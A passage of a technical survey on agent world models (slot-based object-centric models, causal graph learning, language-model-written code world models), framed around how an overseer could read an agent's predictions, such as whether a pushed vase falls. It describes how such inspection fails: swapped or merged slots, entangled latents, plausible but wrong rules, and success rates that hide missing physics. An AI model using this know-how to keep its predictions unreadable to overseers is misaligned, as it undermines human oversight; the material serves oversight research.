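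Nishimoto and Matsubara call p a causality score, by which they mean a dependency between parts of the network, not causal inference. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) use the same mechanism in an agent called COMET. They similarly describe the scores as "learned object-relevance weights rather than independently identified causal effects". The network learns which slots help it choose actions and estimate values, without anyone removing the vase and measuring what changes.

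Since the vase does not affect the value of "always push", a well-trained value network could give it a score near 0. Anyone using a heat map of the scores to see what the agent is paying attention to would then see the vase marked as unimportant just before it falls. The vase can still appear in the predictions, because STICA and COMET apply the scores only in the policy and value networks, and their transition models still predict every slot.

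COMET is also the closest object-centric counterpart to MuZero. It runs Monte Carlo tree search over sets of slots, so every state in the tree is divided into objects. A frozen encoder extracts the slots, usually one for each object the scene might contain and one for the background. COMET then joins the action to each slot separately before predicting that slot at the next step, so the same "push" can affect the gripper and the vase differently. When Vakhitov and colleagues instead generated all the next slots from a single action vector, the agent performed poorly because all the information about the objects had to pass through that vector.

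COMET is also trained to minimize the squared difference between the slots it predicts and those the encoder extracts from the real next frame, a term that MuZero lacks. If the encoder gives the vase a slot, this term pushes the model to predict what happens to the vase even when the reward does not depend on it. An overseer of the tabletop agent could then look for the vase in each branch of the search, whereas MuZero's tree might contain only scores. The overseer would still have to decode the slots. DINOSAUR, one of the encoders COMET uses, learns by reconstructing the features of a pretrained vision network rather than pixels, so its decoder does not produce a picture.

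*Slot-MPC* (2026) notes that most object-centric agents learn a fixed policy instead of planning at decision time. It presents an agent that plans without a search tree. The agent predicts the slots that a sequence of actions would lead to, calculates how small changes to the actions would alter the outcome, and adjusts the actions accordingly. This takes less computation than sampling many sequences and comparing them.

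### When slots and objects do not match

All of these designs are easier to oversee only if the slots correspond to objects. Slots can swap objects between frames, merge an object with the background, or split one object across several slots.

Swaps happen because the slots come in random order. Suppose the model correctly predicts the cube at 3 and the vase at 4, but the encoder returns the two in the opposite order. A slot-by-slot comparison gives an error of (3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)² = 2 for a perfect prediction, and training on that error makes the model worse. An overseer who had labelled slot 2 "vase" would now be watching the cube. STICA reorders the slots to find the closest match before calculating the error. SAVi and COMET start each frame from the previous frame's slots. SlotContrast, a newer encoder, learns to keep each object in the same slot over time. These methods reduce swaps,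 but objects can still drift between slots. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that this contributed to DLPWM's difficulties with control.

Objects often merge with the background because Slot Attention treats the background like everything else. It usually spreads a plain background over all the slots, which Locatello and colleagues consider harmless. Merging is more serious when an object and its surroundings share a slot. Vakhitov and colleagues report that their encoders sometimes put the cube and the background in the same slot in two robot tasks, and they think this hurt COMET's performance. STICA's separate background vector helps, but it could absorb an object that never moves in the training data, such as a vase.

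Splitting an object across slots is sometimes useful, as when SOLD spread its robot over three slots and could represent parts such as the gripper jaws separately. But several slots may also cover the same part of the same object. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, point out that competition between slots does not fix this, because no step in Slot Attention joins two slots. For example, two slots can each take a share of 0.5 in every part of the vase, and the shares still add up to the required 1.

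Their remedy is to merge slots that overlap. If p and q are the shares of two slots in each image region, the overlap is

Σ (p × q) / Σ (p + q − p × q),

where both sums run over all the regions. For the evenly shared vase, every region adds 0.25 to the top and 0.75 to the bottom, so the overlap is 1/3, the highest value that two competing slots can reach. The method replaces the pair that overlaps most with a weighted average and repeats this until no pair exceeds a threshold. On a set of everyday photographs, merging during training raised DINOSAUR's score for matching the outlines of real objects from 44.0 to 47.8. But the method cannot detect a clean split. If one slot takes the left half of the vase and another the right half, their overlap is 0 and they stay separate.

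A frozen encoder can also fail on situations that its training images did not include. SOLD's encoder first learns from random behaviour, in which the robot rarely lifts a block. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the encoder after this stage, the blocks dissolved in the reconstructions as the robot picked them up. Continuing to train the encoder fixed the problem, and SOLD does this by default. COMET keeps its encoders frozen. Such failures are a problem for an overseer because the early images may not include events like a falling vase.

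Standard scores miss some of these faults. The common measure FG-ARI checks how well the slots separate the objects but ignores background pixels, so it does not penalize a slot that holds the cube and a large piece of the table. Chatzisavvas and colleagues leave it out because it favours dividing a scene into too few parts. Another measure, mBO, gives such a slot a low score because it compares the slot's outline with the object's. If the cube covers 20 pixels and its slot covers those and 60 pixels of table, the overlap is 20/80 = 0.25. A score calculated frame by frame also misses swaps, so *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of both measures that follow the slots through a whole video.

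The agent's performance is not a reliable check either. Nazirjonov and colleagues compared two encoders on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. SlotContrast gave the agent, the block and the target a slot each, while an older encoder, VideoSAUR, broke objects up and mixed them with the background. With no other help, the agent succeeded 84.7% of the time with SlotContrast and 74.7% with VideoSAUR. But the VideoSAUR agent reached 85.3% once it also received readings of its own position and movement and trained on predicting hidden slots from visible ones, so an overseer who saw only the success rates could not have told which agent's slots matched the objects.

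## What makes a world model causal?

A causal world model has to represent correctly which variables affect which others, so that its predictions stay accurate when someone changes one of them. A model can give the cube and the vase separate slots without representing whether the cube moves the vase.

### Parents and interventions

Most causal world models use a *factored* transition model. The state consists of separate variables, and each variable's next value depends only on its *parents*, the current variables and actions that affect it directly:

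p(next state | state, action) = p(next x₁ | parents of x₁) × p(next x₂ | parents of x₂) × …

An arrow from each parent to the variable it affects gives the causal graph. On the table, if the cube is always either between the gripper and the vase or off the table, the parents are:

| Next position of | Parents |
|---|---|
| Gripper | gripper, action |
| Cube | cube, gripper, action |
| Vase | vase, cube, gripper, action |

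This graph has nine of the twelve possible arrows. The three missing arrows mean that the cube and vase never affect the gripper, and the vase never affects the cube.

An *intervention* sets one variable from outside. It removes the arrows into that variable, because the usual causes no longer determine its value, and leaves all other arrows in place. Taking the cube away before the second push is an intervention, and it distinguishes the two explanations for the vase's movement given at the start of this report.

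The cube affects the vase only when it touches both the vase and the gripper, so the arrow from cube to vase matters only in some states. At the start, in state (1, 2, 4), a push leaves the vase at 4 whether the cube is at 2, at 3 or off the table. In state (2, 3, 4), a push moves the vase to 5 if the cube is there and leaves it at 4 if the cube is gone.

A fixed graph cannot represent that the cube affects the vase only some of the time. If the graph omits the arrow from the cube to the vase, the model can't distinguish a push that reaches the vase through the cube from a push into empty space. If the graph includes the arrow, the model uses the cube's position to predict the vase even when the two are far apart, and a cube in an unfamiliar place may make that prediction wrong.

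### Testing one arrow at a time

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, learn a fixed graph from data. Their method, CDL, predicts each variable twice for every candidate parent, once from the action and all current variables and once with the candidate left out. It then averages

log [p(next value | everything) / p(next value | everything except the candidate)]

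over the data. This average is the conditional mutual information, and CDL keeps the arrow if it exceeds a threshold.

Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per arrow is enough under certain assumptions. The variables must describe the full state, each must depend on its own previous value, and effects must take one time step. The variables must also change independently of each other, given the present state and action. The data must be *faithful* to the graph, meaning that no real effect is hidden because another cancels it out.

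Suppose the gripper pushes with one position between it and the vase, and the cube occupies that position half the time. A model given the cube's position assigns the correct outcome a probability of 1, while a model without it assigns 0.5, so their log probabilities differ by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In all other states the difference is 0. If such pushes make up 5% of the data, the average difference is about 0.035, which is above 0.01, a threshold Wang and colleagues used in some experiments. If they make up 1%, the average is about 0.007 and CDL drops the arrow.

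The result was similar in the robot simulation, where an arm shared a table with a movable cube, two objects it could not move and three drifting markers. CDL classified 90.2% of the 552 possible arrows correctly. Of the arrows it drew, 98.0% were real, but it found only 61.2% of the real arrows. It missed many of the arrows from the two immovable objects, which can block the arm, because the arm seldom ran into them. An overseer relying on this graph would be least informed about rare collisions.

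The graph helped most when conditions changed. In a simulated chemistry task, where changing one object's colour changes the colours of others, Wang and colleagues moved the objects to positions far outside the training range. The positions do not affect the colours. In one version of the task, CDL predicted 97.3% of colours correctly both before and after the change, while a rival method that allows each variable only one parent fell from 88.0% to 35.7%. Dense models, which predict each variable from all the others, lost 60% to 90% of their accuracy in some of the harder environments. CDL had no advantage in a grid world where every object could push or block every other, since the correct graph there has every possible arrow.

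CDL also uses the graph to drop variables that the agent can't affect and that don't influence anything it can affect, such as a clock on the wall. It keeps the vase because pushes can move it, even if no reward depends on it. A value-equivalent model may leave the vase out. But CDL starts from a supplied list of variables, so it can't add a rug that isn't on the list.

### Graphs that change with the state

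*Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single graph with several. Its method, FCDL, sorts each combination of state and action into one of 16 groups and learns a separate graph for each group. A penalty on the number of arrows favours groups in which few variables matter. In the table example, one group could contain the pushes where the cube can reach the vase, and only that group's graph would need the arrow from cube to vase.

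The main test was another version of the chemistry task, with ten objects. Normally, several objects can influence an object's colour. When the first object is red, however, it is the only other object that matters. Hwang and colleagues kept it red during testing and corrupted the readings of some of the objects that had become irrelevant. The models then had to predict the colours of the remaining objects:

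| Model | Accuracy in familiar conditions | Accuracy with two corrupted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 88.3% | 31.1% |
| Correct fixed graph | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| CDL | 89.2% | 35.6% |
| FCDL | 89.5% | 66.4% |

Random guessing would score 20%. The correct fixed graph did little better than the dense network because it includes every arrow that is ever active, so it passed the corrupted readings on to the predictions. FCDL's score is an average over eight runs, with a spread of about 12 points. Its lead over CDL shrank to 6.9 points (49.1% against 42.2%) when six objects were corrupted.

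The advantage carried over only partly to control. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a ball that may be magnetic, FCDL's average reward fell from 8.5 in training to 4.8 under changed conditions, while CDL's fell from 8.8 to 1.1.

A later method adds deliberate experiments. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, give the example of a door that opens when pushed, unless it is locked. An agent that has only encountered unlocked doors has no data on locked ones. Their agent therefore receives a bonus for visiting states where it is unsure which arrows exist, and it checks by setting variables directly. On the chemistry task with two corrupted objects, it scored 63.2%, compared with 57.8% for FCDL in the same set of experiments. Both scores varied by 10 points or more between runs, so this is weak evidence that the new method is better.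 Without the direct checks, its score fell to 48.3%, though the checks made little difference on a second version of the task.

### Hiding objects during training

The methods so far need a list of variables such as positions and colours. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) starts from slots instead and does not learn an explicit graph. During training, the model hides some objects' slots in every past frame except the first, then has to fill in the hidden slots as well as predict the future. If it hides the vase after the first frame, and the gripper and the cube move from (1, 2) to (3, 4), it has to infer from their movement that the vase is now at 5, which it cannot do just by extrapolating each object's earlier behaviour.

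Nam and colleagues tested this on videos of colliding objects, with questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Accuracy rose from 47.7% with no slots hidden to 68.8% when the model hid four of its seven slots. How many slots to hide depends on the encoder. With an older encoder, accuracy was 41.1% with no slots hidden, 60.2% with two hidden, and 34.1% with four hidden.

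Hiding also helped with planning, raising the success rate at pushing a T-shaped block from 76.0% to 88.7%. DINO-WM, which uses features from the whole image, reached 91.3% but took more than eight times as long to plan.

Nam and colleagues use "causal" to mean that past states help predict future ones in a way that remains stable when some objects are hidden. They don't claim that the model finds true causes. Suppose a lamp's shadow always moves with the vase and has its own slot. When the vase is hidden, the shadow predicts its position very well, but moving the shadow would not move the vase. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) make the same distinction and train on simulated interventions instead.

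### How sparse are real robot tasks?

Learning a graph is useful mainly if the graph is sparse, meaning that most possible arrows are absent. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked whether the graphs are sparse in eight standard simulated robot tasks. Using the simulator rather than a learned model, they calculated how a tiny change in each current variable would alter each variable at the next time step. If the effect was zero in every sampled state, the arrow between those two variables might be absent.

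In four of the eight tasks, every possible arrow between state variables appeared in at least one sample. In the other four, between 5.25% and 18.75% of possible arrows never appeared. These percentages are upper limits on the share of arrows that are always absent, since an effect that was zero in every sample might be nonzero outside the samples.

Many arrows switched off part of the time, often depending on contact. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, fewer variables affected each other while the object turned freely than while the finger pushed it. These patterns tended to last several steps and then change abruptly. These changes are a problem for methods such as CDL that learn one fixed graph, but they support the idea behind FCDL.

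Pandaram and colleagues trained simple networks to predict a simulator's next state, and the networks used many connections that do not exist in the simulator. Even when the researchers supplied the correct effects during training, the networks remained far less sparse than the simulator's dynamics.

The study may understate how sparse other settings are. Its variables are mostly the positions and speeds of connected parts, such as the joints of a running robot, where moving one joint affects the rest of the body. Separate objects on a table should have fewer permanent links. The data also came from trained agents doing their tasks well, which may spend more time in contact with objects than less skilled agents would.

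### Which variables are the real ones?

A causal graph is only as meaningful as the variables in it. A model is *identifiable* if no other model would fit the data equally well. Finding the arrows is comparatively manageable when the variables are given, because causes come before effects and each arrow must therefore run from the present step to the next. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) includes a proof that the data determine a single graph in this setting, under the same faithfulness and independence assumptions that CDL makes.

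If an agent has to find its own variables in images, several sets of variables usually fit the data. Some of the differences between them are harmless. For example, *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) describes two models that store a red block and a blue block in opposite slots. The models make the same predictions and decisions once the labels are swapped.

Mixed variables are a bigger problem. The earlier encoding of the table was z1 = g + c + v, z2 = g − c and z3 = c − 2v. Suppose someone intervenes on z1 alone, changing it from 7 to 12 while z2 stays at −1 and z3 at −6. The decoded state changes from (1, 2, 4) to (3, 4, 5), so changing one variable in the model has moved all three objects on the table. An overseer could not read from a graph over z1, z2 and z3 what happens if somebody moves only the vase.

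Kori and Russo collect the conditions under which data rule out such mixtures. Some assumptions determine the latent state only up to an invertible linear mixture plus constants, so they would still allow z1, z2 and z3. Stronger ones leave open only the order of the variables and the scale and offset of each. All of these assumptions concern how the world generates the data, and a good prediction score does not confirm them.

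Experiments can provide some of the missing information. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose actions that reveal hidden differences, such as lifting two cubes to find out which is heavier. However, they aim to recover the part of the latent state that matters for the task, not the exact variables.

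Recorded actions can also mislead a model that has the right variables. Suppose a human operator made the training recordings and pushed towards the vase only when it was glued down, which the cameras couldn't show. No push in the recordings moves the vase, so a model trained on them will predict that a push is safe, which is correct for that operator's pushes but not for the agent's. The usual remedy, as Kori and Russo state, is to choose actions at random or to include in the state everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

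### What capable agents must know

Two theorems show what an agent of any architecture must have learned, given what it can do.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well across a large set of changes to the process generating its data must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. Here, performing well means keeping *regret*, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible, below some limit. The paper also proves that the approximation becomes exact as the agent approaches optimal performance.

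The theorem therefore applies to agents that are already robust, and doesn't guarantee that training will produce such agents. Regret depends only on the agent's objective, so if the vase never affects the reward, an agent can have zero regret under every change without knowing how the vase moves.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The agent sees the full state. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

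An outsider can then recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent choices. For example, one option could require a push to slip at most k times in 100 tries, and the other could require it to slip more than k times. An agent that knows the push slips about one time in ten will switch options when k is near 10. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

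√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for goals of 11 steps and 0.045 for goals of 101 steps. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.001 and 101 steps, the limit on the error is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent might treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for the immediate results of its actions, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

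The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, so it doesn't apply to the table example, where no action brings back a fallen vase. An agent there may still have a good model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one, even though irreversible damage is what an overseer would most like to foresee.

Both theorems concern what information the agent must have, not how it stores it, so neither implies that anyone can read the model inside the agent. An entangled network could satisfy the premises just as well as a set of labelled variables could. The recovery method of Richens and colleagues treats the agent as a black box. It relies on queries about states that the outsider can already name, and for a robot with a camera, naming them is much of the difficulty. The outsider must also know which goal the agent is pursuing at each query, so the method can help an overseer learn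 what the agent predicts but not what it intends.

Even an explicit causal graph may need interpreting before anyone can check it. In *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022), a model trained on images of moving particles learned a graph with 73 of 288 possible arrows, but the arrows connected numbered dimensions of its latent state. To check the graph, the researchers first had to work out that dimension 6 appeared to follow the yellow particle's horizontal position and dimension 8 the blue one's.

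## Can a world model be written as readable rules or code?

If a world model is a program with named variables, nobody has to work out which number follows the vase. The whole tabletop fits into eight lines of pseudocode:

```
1  step(gripper, cube, vase, action):
2      if action is "push":
3          gripper = gripper + 1
4          if cube == gripper: cube = cube + 1
5          if vase == gripper or vase == cube: vase = vase + 1
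6      fallen = (vase > 5)
7      reward = 1 if cube == 5, otherwise 0
8      return gripper, cube, vase, fallen, reward
```

A double equals sign tests whether two positions are the same. Starting from (1, 2, 4), three calls with "push" give the same results as the three pushes in the opening example. The third call moves the vase to position 6, which is off the table, and its output includes both the fallen vase and the reward of 1.

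Reading the program shows that every plan that earns the reward, however long, knocks the vase off the table. A rollout can show this for only one plan at a time. The vase starts ahead of the cube, and line 5 moves the vase forward whenever the cube reaches it, so the vase stays ahead. Line 7 gives a reward only when the cube is at 5, and by then the vase must be at 6 or beyond, which is off the table.

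*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an environment's source code a "readable world model". In that paper, AI coding agents study the code and then write a policy. An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have this code and has to write its own version from what it observes.

### Learning a program from its mistakes

Most recent methods have a large language model write the program. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the alternative, having the language model predict each next state itself, as costly, slow and unreliable. A finished program runs without the language model, so people can inspect, replay and verify it separately, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out.

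Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an early agent of this type. It receives each state as a list of objects with names, positions and properties such as "locked", and it learns in a loop:

1. The agent acts at random for at least ten steps and stores every transition.
2. GPT-4 sees a sample of these transitions and writes two Python functions, one for the next state and one for the reward.
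3. The system runs the program on all the stored transitions.
4. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the program and the failed cases and repairs the code.
5. Once the program passes, a planner uses it to choose actions. A new transition that the program gets wrong restarts the repairs.

Suppose the tabletop agent has recorded only the first push. A program that moves the gripper and the cube but ignores the vase passes every test. On the second push, the program predicts that the vase stays at position 4, but the recording shows it at position 5. Given this counterexample, the language model adds something like line 5.

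WorldCoder also requires optimism, meaning that the program must predict that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. Before the agent has earned any reward, the language model has to invent a reward rule that looks achievable. An agent told to open a door with a key might first assume that touching the key earns a reward, which at least gets it to the key. Anyone reading the code at this stage would find a reward that the environment has never given.

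Tang and colleagues prove that the agent needs at most D × (K + 1) actions to reach its goal. D is the number of actions in the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one rules out a program that all the others allow. With D = 20 and K = 9, the agent needs at most 200 actions. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, a perfect planner and a true program among the candidates. Like the theorem about general agents, it gives no guarantee when an event such as the vase's fall is irreversible.

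In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder learned a working model from 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data surely included text about Sokoban, but ReAct, an agent in which the language model reasons in text before each move, solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder still worked when Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working while a box blocks them. Writing the model cost about $15 in language-model use, and acting afterwards added nothing to that cost. Levels with five or more boxes remained too hard for the planner.

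*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to ten board and card games. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Python program for each game from its written rules and five recorded games. Each recorded transition became a set of tests, and Gemini had up to 500 calls to fix the failures. The agent chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search over the program, with 1,000 simulations per move.

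In nine of the ten games, this agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly. Lehrach and colleagues had invented four of the games, so Gemini could not have seen those in training. In the five games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as the same search did using the true game code. The clear failure was gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After all 500 calls, the program still got more than a fifth of new transitions wrong.

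Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* aims to have much smaller language models write such game programs. *OPINE-World* tackles ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its agent writes its current guess about the goal into the code as a true-or-false test, which a reader can inspect.

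### Readable and wrong

A program can pass every test and still contain an error, as the eight lines above do. If the vase is between the gripper and the cube, at (1, 3, 2), a push should move all three objects to (2, 4, 3). Line 4 leaves the cube at 3 because the gripper hasn't reached it, and line 5 then moves the vase to 3 as well, so the two objects share a position. Recordings in which the cube is always in front of the vase would never expose this error, but a careful reader might notice it in the code.

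The game programs had errors of this sort. In Bargaining, a negotiation game, the program passed every test from the five recorded games but got 1.7% of new transitions wrong. In Hand of War, one of the invented card games, the program got 1.9% wrong. These error rates are small, but a search that looks many moves ahead can run into a faulty rule repeatedly.

Hidden information makes checking harder still. In one experiment, Lehrach and colleagues withheld the other players' cards even from the recordings, so the tests could check only whether the program reproduced what the player saw. Its hidden variables could have sensible names without matching the real ones. *Mind-Studio* (2026) similarly criticizes many methods for reproducing observed transitions without capturing the mechanism behind them, including the order of updates. For example, if lines 4 and 5 were swapped, the program would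 still predict the first push correctly but get the second wrong.

A rule can also be short, clear and accurate on nearly all the data, yet give the wrong cause. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports one such rule, found with a tool called COMET, which is unrelated to the tree-search agent of the same name. COMET extracts rules from Atari games by reading the emulator's memory. It uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to link what is on the screen to the numbers in memory. For example, it can find that the ball's height equals one memory value minus 14, and that this value increases at each step by the number in another cell. A language model then labels that cell as the ball's vertical speed.

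COMET correctly identified the memory cells that hold the objects' properties in Pong from one human-played game of about 8,000 steps. But its rule for the opponent's paddle sets the paddle's speed from the ball's speed. In the real game, the paddle moves up or down depending on whether the ball is above or below it. The two speeds nearly always agree, and the regression selected the simpler formula. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether the paddle's rule changes with it. They had made such changes by hand to check other variables but had not yet built this step into the tool.

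### Longer programs

WorldCoder looks for one program that explains everything, which becomes difficult as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, combine hundreds of small programs instead. Each covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system treats each program's output as a probability distribution peaked at the predicted value, and multiplies the distributions:

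p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

The exponents θ are weights that the system fits to the data. It deletes programs whose weights are too low.

Suppose two programs predict the vase's position after the second push on the tabletop. The first, with a weight of 1, encodes the rule that vases stay put and gives position 4 a probability of 0.9 and position 5 a probability of 0.1. The second, with a weight of 2, encodes the rule that a pushed cube moves the vase it touches and gives the same positions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results gives 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for position 4 and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for position 5. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give position 5 a probability of 0.9. A program whose rule doesn't cover the vase assigns all positions the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

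Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games. PoE-World and WorldCoder each received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and then took at most 3,000 further steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm without a world model, had far more practice:

| Agent | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | 100 |
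| PPO, 20 million steps | +17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned quickly but still lost badly at Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with rare rewards, it was the only agent to collect a key, which is worth 100 points. In a separate count, though, its plans succeeded in only five of nine tries. Its model predicted the whole next observation correctly in 31% of randomly chosen frames from that game.

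The PoE-World model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. WorldCoder's program is much easier to read, but it lets the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game, while PoE-World's represents platforms and ladders properly. An overseer who wants to know what the PoE-World model predicts for one object would, in practice, have to run it, because other rules with larger weights may override the relevant one.

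### Contact

Collisions are simple on a table with six positions. With continuous positions, the model has to work out exactly when two shapes touch, where, and how hard. Bai (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, tested code models on four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm, moving a cube with a gripper, and pushing a T-shaped block. The models learned from exact simulator positions and all used the same planner within each task. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts:

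| Model | Two rooms | Arm | Cube | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | 60% | 6% | 74% | 0% |
| PoE-World | 6% | 18% | 84% | 0% |
| PatchWorld | 98% | 8% | 66% | 0% |
| VisualPatchWorld | 96% | 72% | 86% | 22% |
| True physics engine | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |

*PatchWorld* (2026) also uses a language model to repair programs from counterexamples. Bai had to adapt all three earlier systems to these tasks, so the scores may understate what the originals could do. LeWorldModel, the small entangled model that learns from images, reached 96% on the pushing task.

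The programs written by language models either left the block frozen or made it jump hundreds of pixels. VisualPatchWorld instead chooses from a small family of possible laws that a person supplies for each task. It runs short experiments to make the choice, for example to find out whether a block keeps sliding once the pushing stops, and then fits the constants in the chosen law by minimising the prediction error over several steps. The chosen law had a sensible form for contact, but the fitted model still predicted far too little movement. In one episode, it predicted 16 units when the block moved 140. Success at pushing rose from 22% to 96% when the true physics engine rechecked the most promising 30% of plans, but this remedy requires having that engine.

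In the two-room task, the fitted program has no term for walls. Its predicted paths go straight through them, yet the agent succeeds 96% of the time because it keeps observing its real position and planning again. The success rate doesn't reveal the omission, but it is easy to find in the code. A summary of the code is less reliable, since a description of this program elsewhere in the same paper mentions wall and door constraints.

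### Where the symbols come from

All of these programs need objects' positions as input, such as "vase at 4", which a camera doesn't provide. Dillies and colleagues read them from the emulator's memory, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used an object detector that they had to patch by hand for each game, so they tested only two. When Bai used purpose-built software to read positions from images, success on the cube task fell from 86% to 66%. A general vision-language model usually named the objects in the pushing task correctly but misplaced them by 236 pixels on average, compared with about 2 for the purpose-built software.

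*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns both its objects and its rules from pixels. It represents each image as a set of coloured blobs, each with a position, a colour and a size. Its rules are a small shared library of linear motions rather than code, and each motion has the form next state = D × state + b. One motion might describe a ball in free flight and another a paddle moving left. Another component chooses the motion for each object from the action, the object's type, and the type and distance of the nearest other object. On the tabletop, a "stay" motion would add 0 to the vase's position and a "pushed" motion would add 1.

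AXIOM did better than deep reinforcement learning on ten simple games when each agent had only 10,000 steps. The games use plain single-coloured shapes, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform on cluttered camera images. Its predictions could also suffer from considering only the nearest object. In both (2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4), the vase's nearest neighbour is the cube, one position away, but a push moves the vase only in the first state, where the gripper also touches the cube.

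Another compromise keeps the states readable and lets a neural network learn the transitions. *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) does this with a method called MEAD. A state is a list of items with attributes, such as "potion: in inventory". An abstract action specifies one item and the attribute it should have next, and a separate low-level policy tries to bring about that change. The network predicts only the probability that the action will succeed. A person can therefore understand what each prediction means, but cannot read how the network computed it.

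During exploration, MEAD prioritizes combinations of state and action that it has rarely tried. To reach a goal, it searches for the sequence of steps most likely to succeed. For example, a plan whose three steps have success probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 has a 96% chance of success overall. An overseer can read each step.

GX-Chen and colleagues compared MEAD with DreamerV3 and PPO on crafting games and on MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks that are hard to explore. All three received the same item-and-attribute states. MEAD needed roughly a tenth of DreamerV3's data, and DreamerV3 needed far less than PPO. On a task that takes at least six steps, MEAD usually succeeded, while the other agents never found the solution. The main experiments used a given mapping from observations to items. A network trained to do the mapping worked about as well in one task but required 100,000 labelled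 transitions. The attributes must be discrete, so MEAD can't represent an exact position or speed.

MEAD's simplest assumption, and the one that matters most for the vase, is that an action such as "cube: at goal" has only two possible outcomes. Either the cube is at the goal and everything else is as before, or nothing has changed. The model therefore cannot predict that the vase will fall as a side effect. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several items sometimes change at once. Their agent handles this by observing the result and planning again, which works for reaching a goal but happens only after the vase has broken.

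## Do object-centric agents perform as well as entangled ones?

Few developers would divide a world model into objects if doing so made agents much worse, however much it helped an overseer. In published comparisons, object-centric agents do far better than entangled ones at picking out one object by comparing it with the rest, but they often tie or lose at gripping and lifting an object.

All of these results depend partly on chance, because training involves random choices such as the network's starting weights. A number called the *seed* determines these choices, so researchers repeat each run with several seeds and report the average. Most of the studies below used three seeds.

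### Picking out the right object

Mosbach and colleagues tested SOLD on eight simulated tasks of their own design. A robot arm has to reach a target, push a block to a marked spot, or pick a block up and carry it there, usually with other objects around. In four tasks the target is red or, in one of them, the reddest object present. In the other four it is the odd one out, the only object of its colour. An attempt succeeds if the arm or the block ends within 5 centimetres of its goal. The success rates are averages over three seeds:

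| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red target | 87.4% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Reach the reddest target | 45.6% | 79.1% | 91.1% |
| Push the red block | 97.1% | 72.7% | 82.8% |
| Pick up the red block | 96.7% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Reach the odd one out | 14.6% | 31.4% | 91.8% |
| Reach the odd one out among groups | 13.9% | 15.7% | 69.6% |
| Push the odd one out | 70.0% | 12.2% | 80.6% |
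| Pick up the odd one out | 33.9% | 9.8% | 56.4% |

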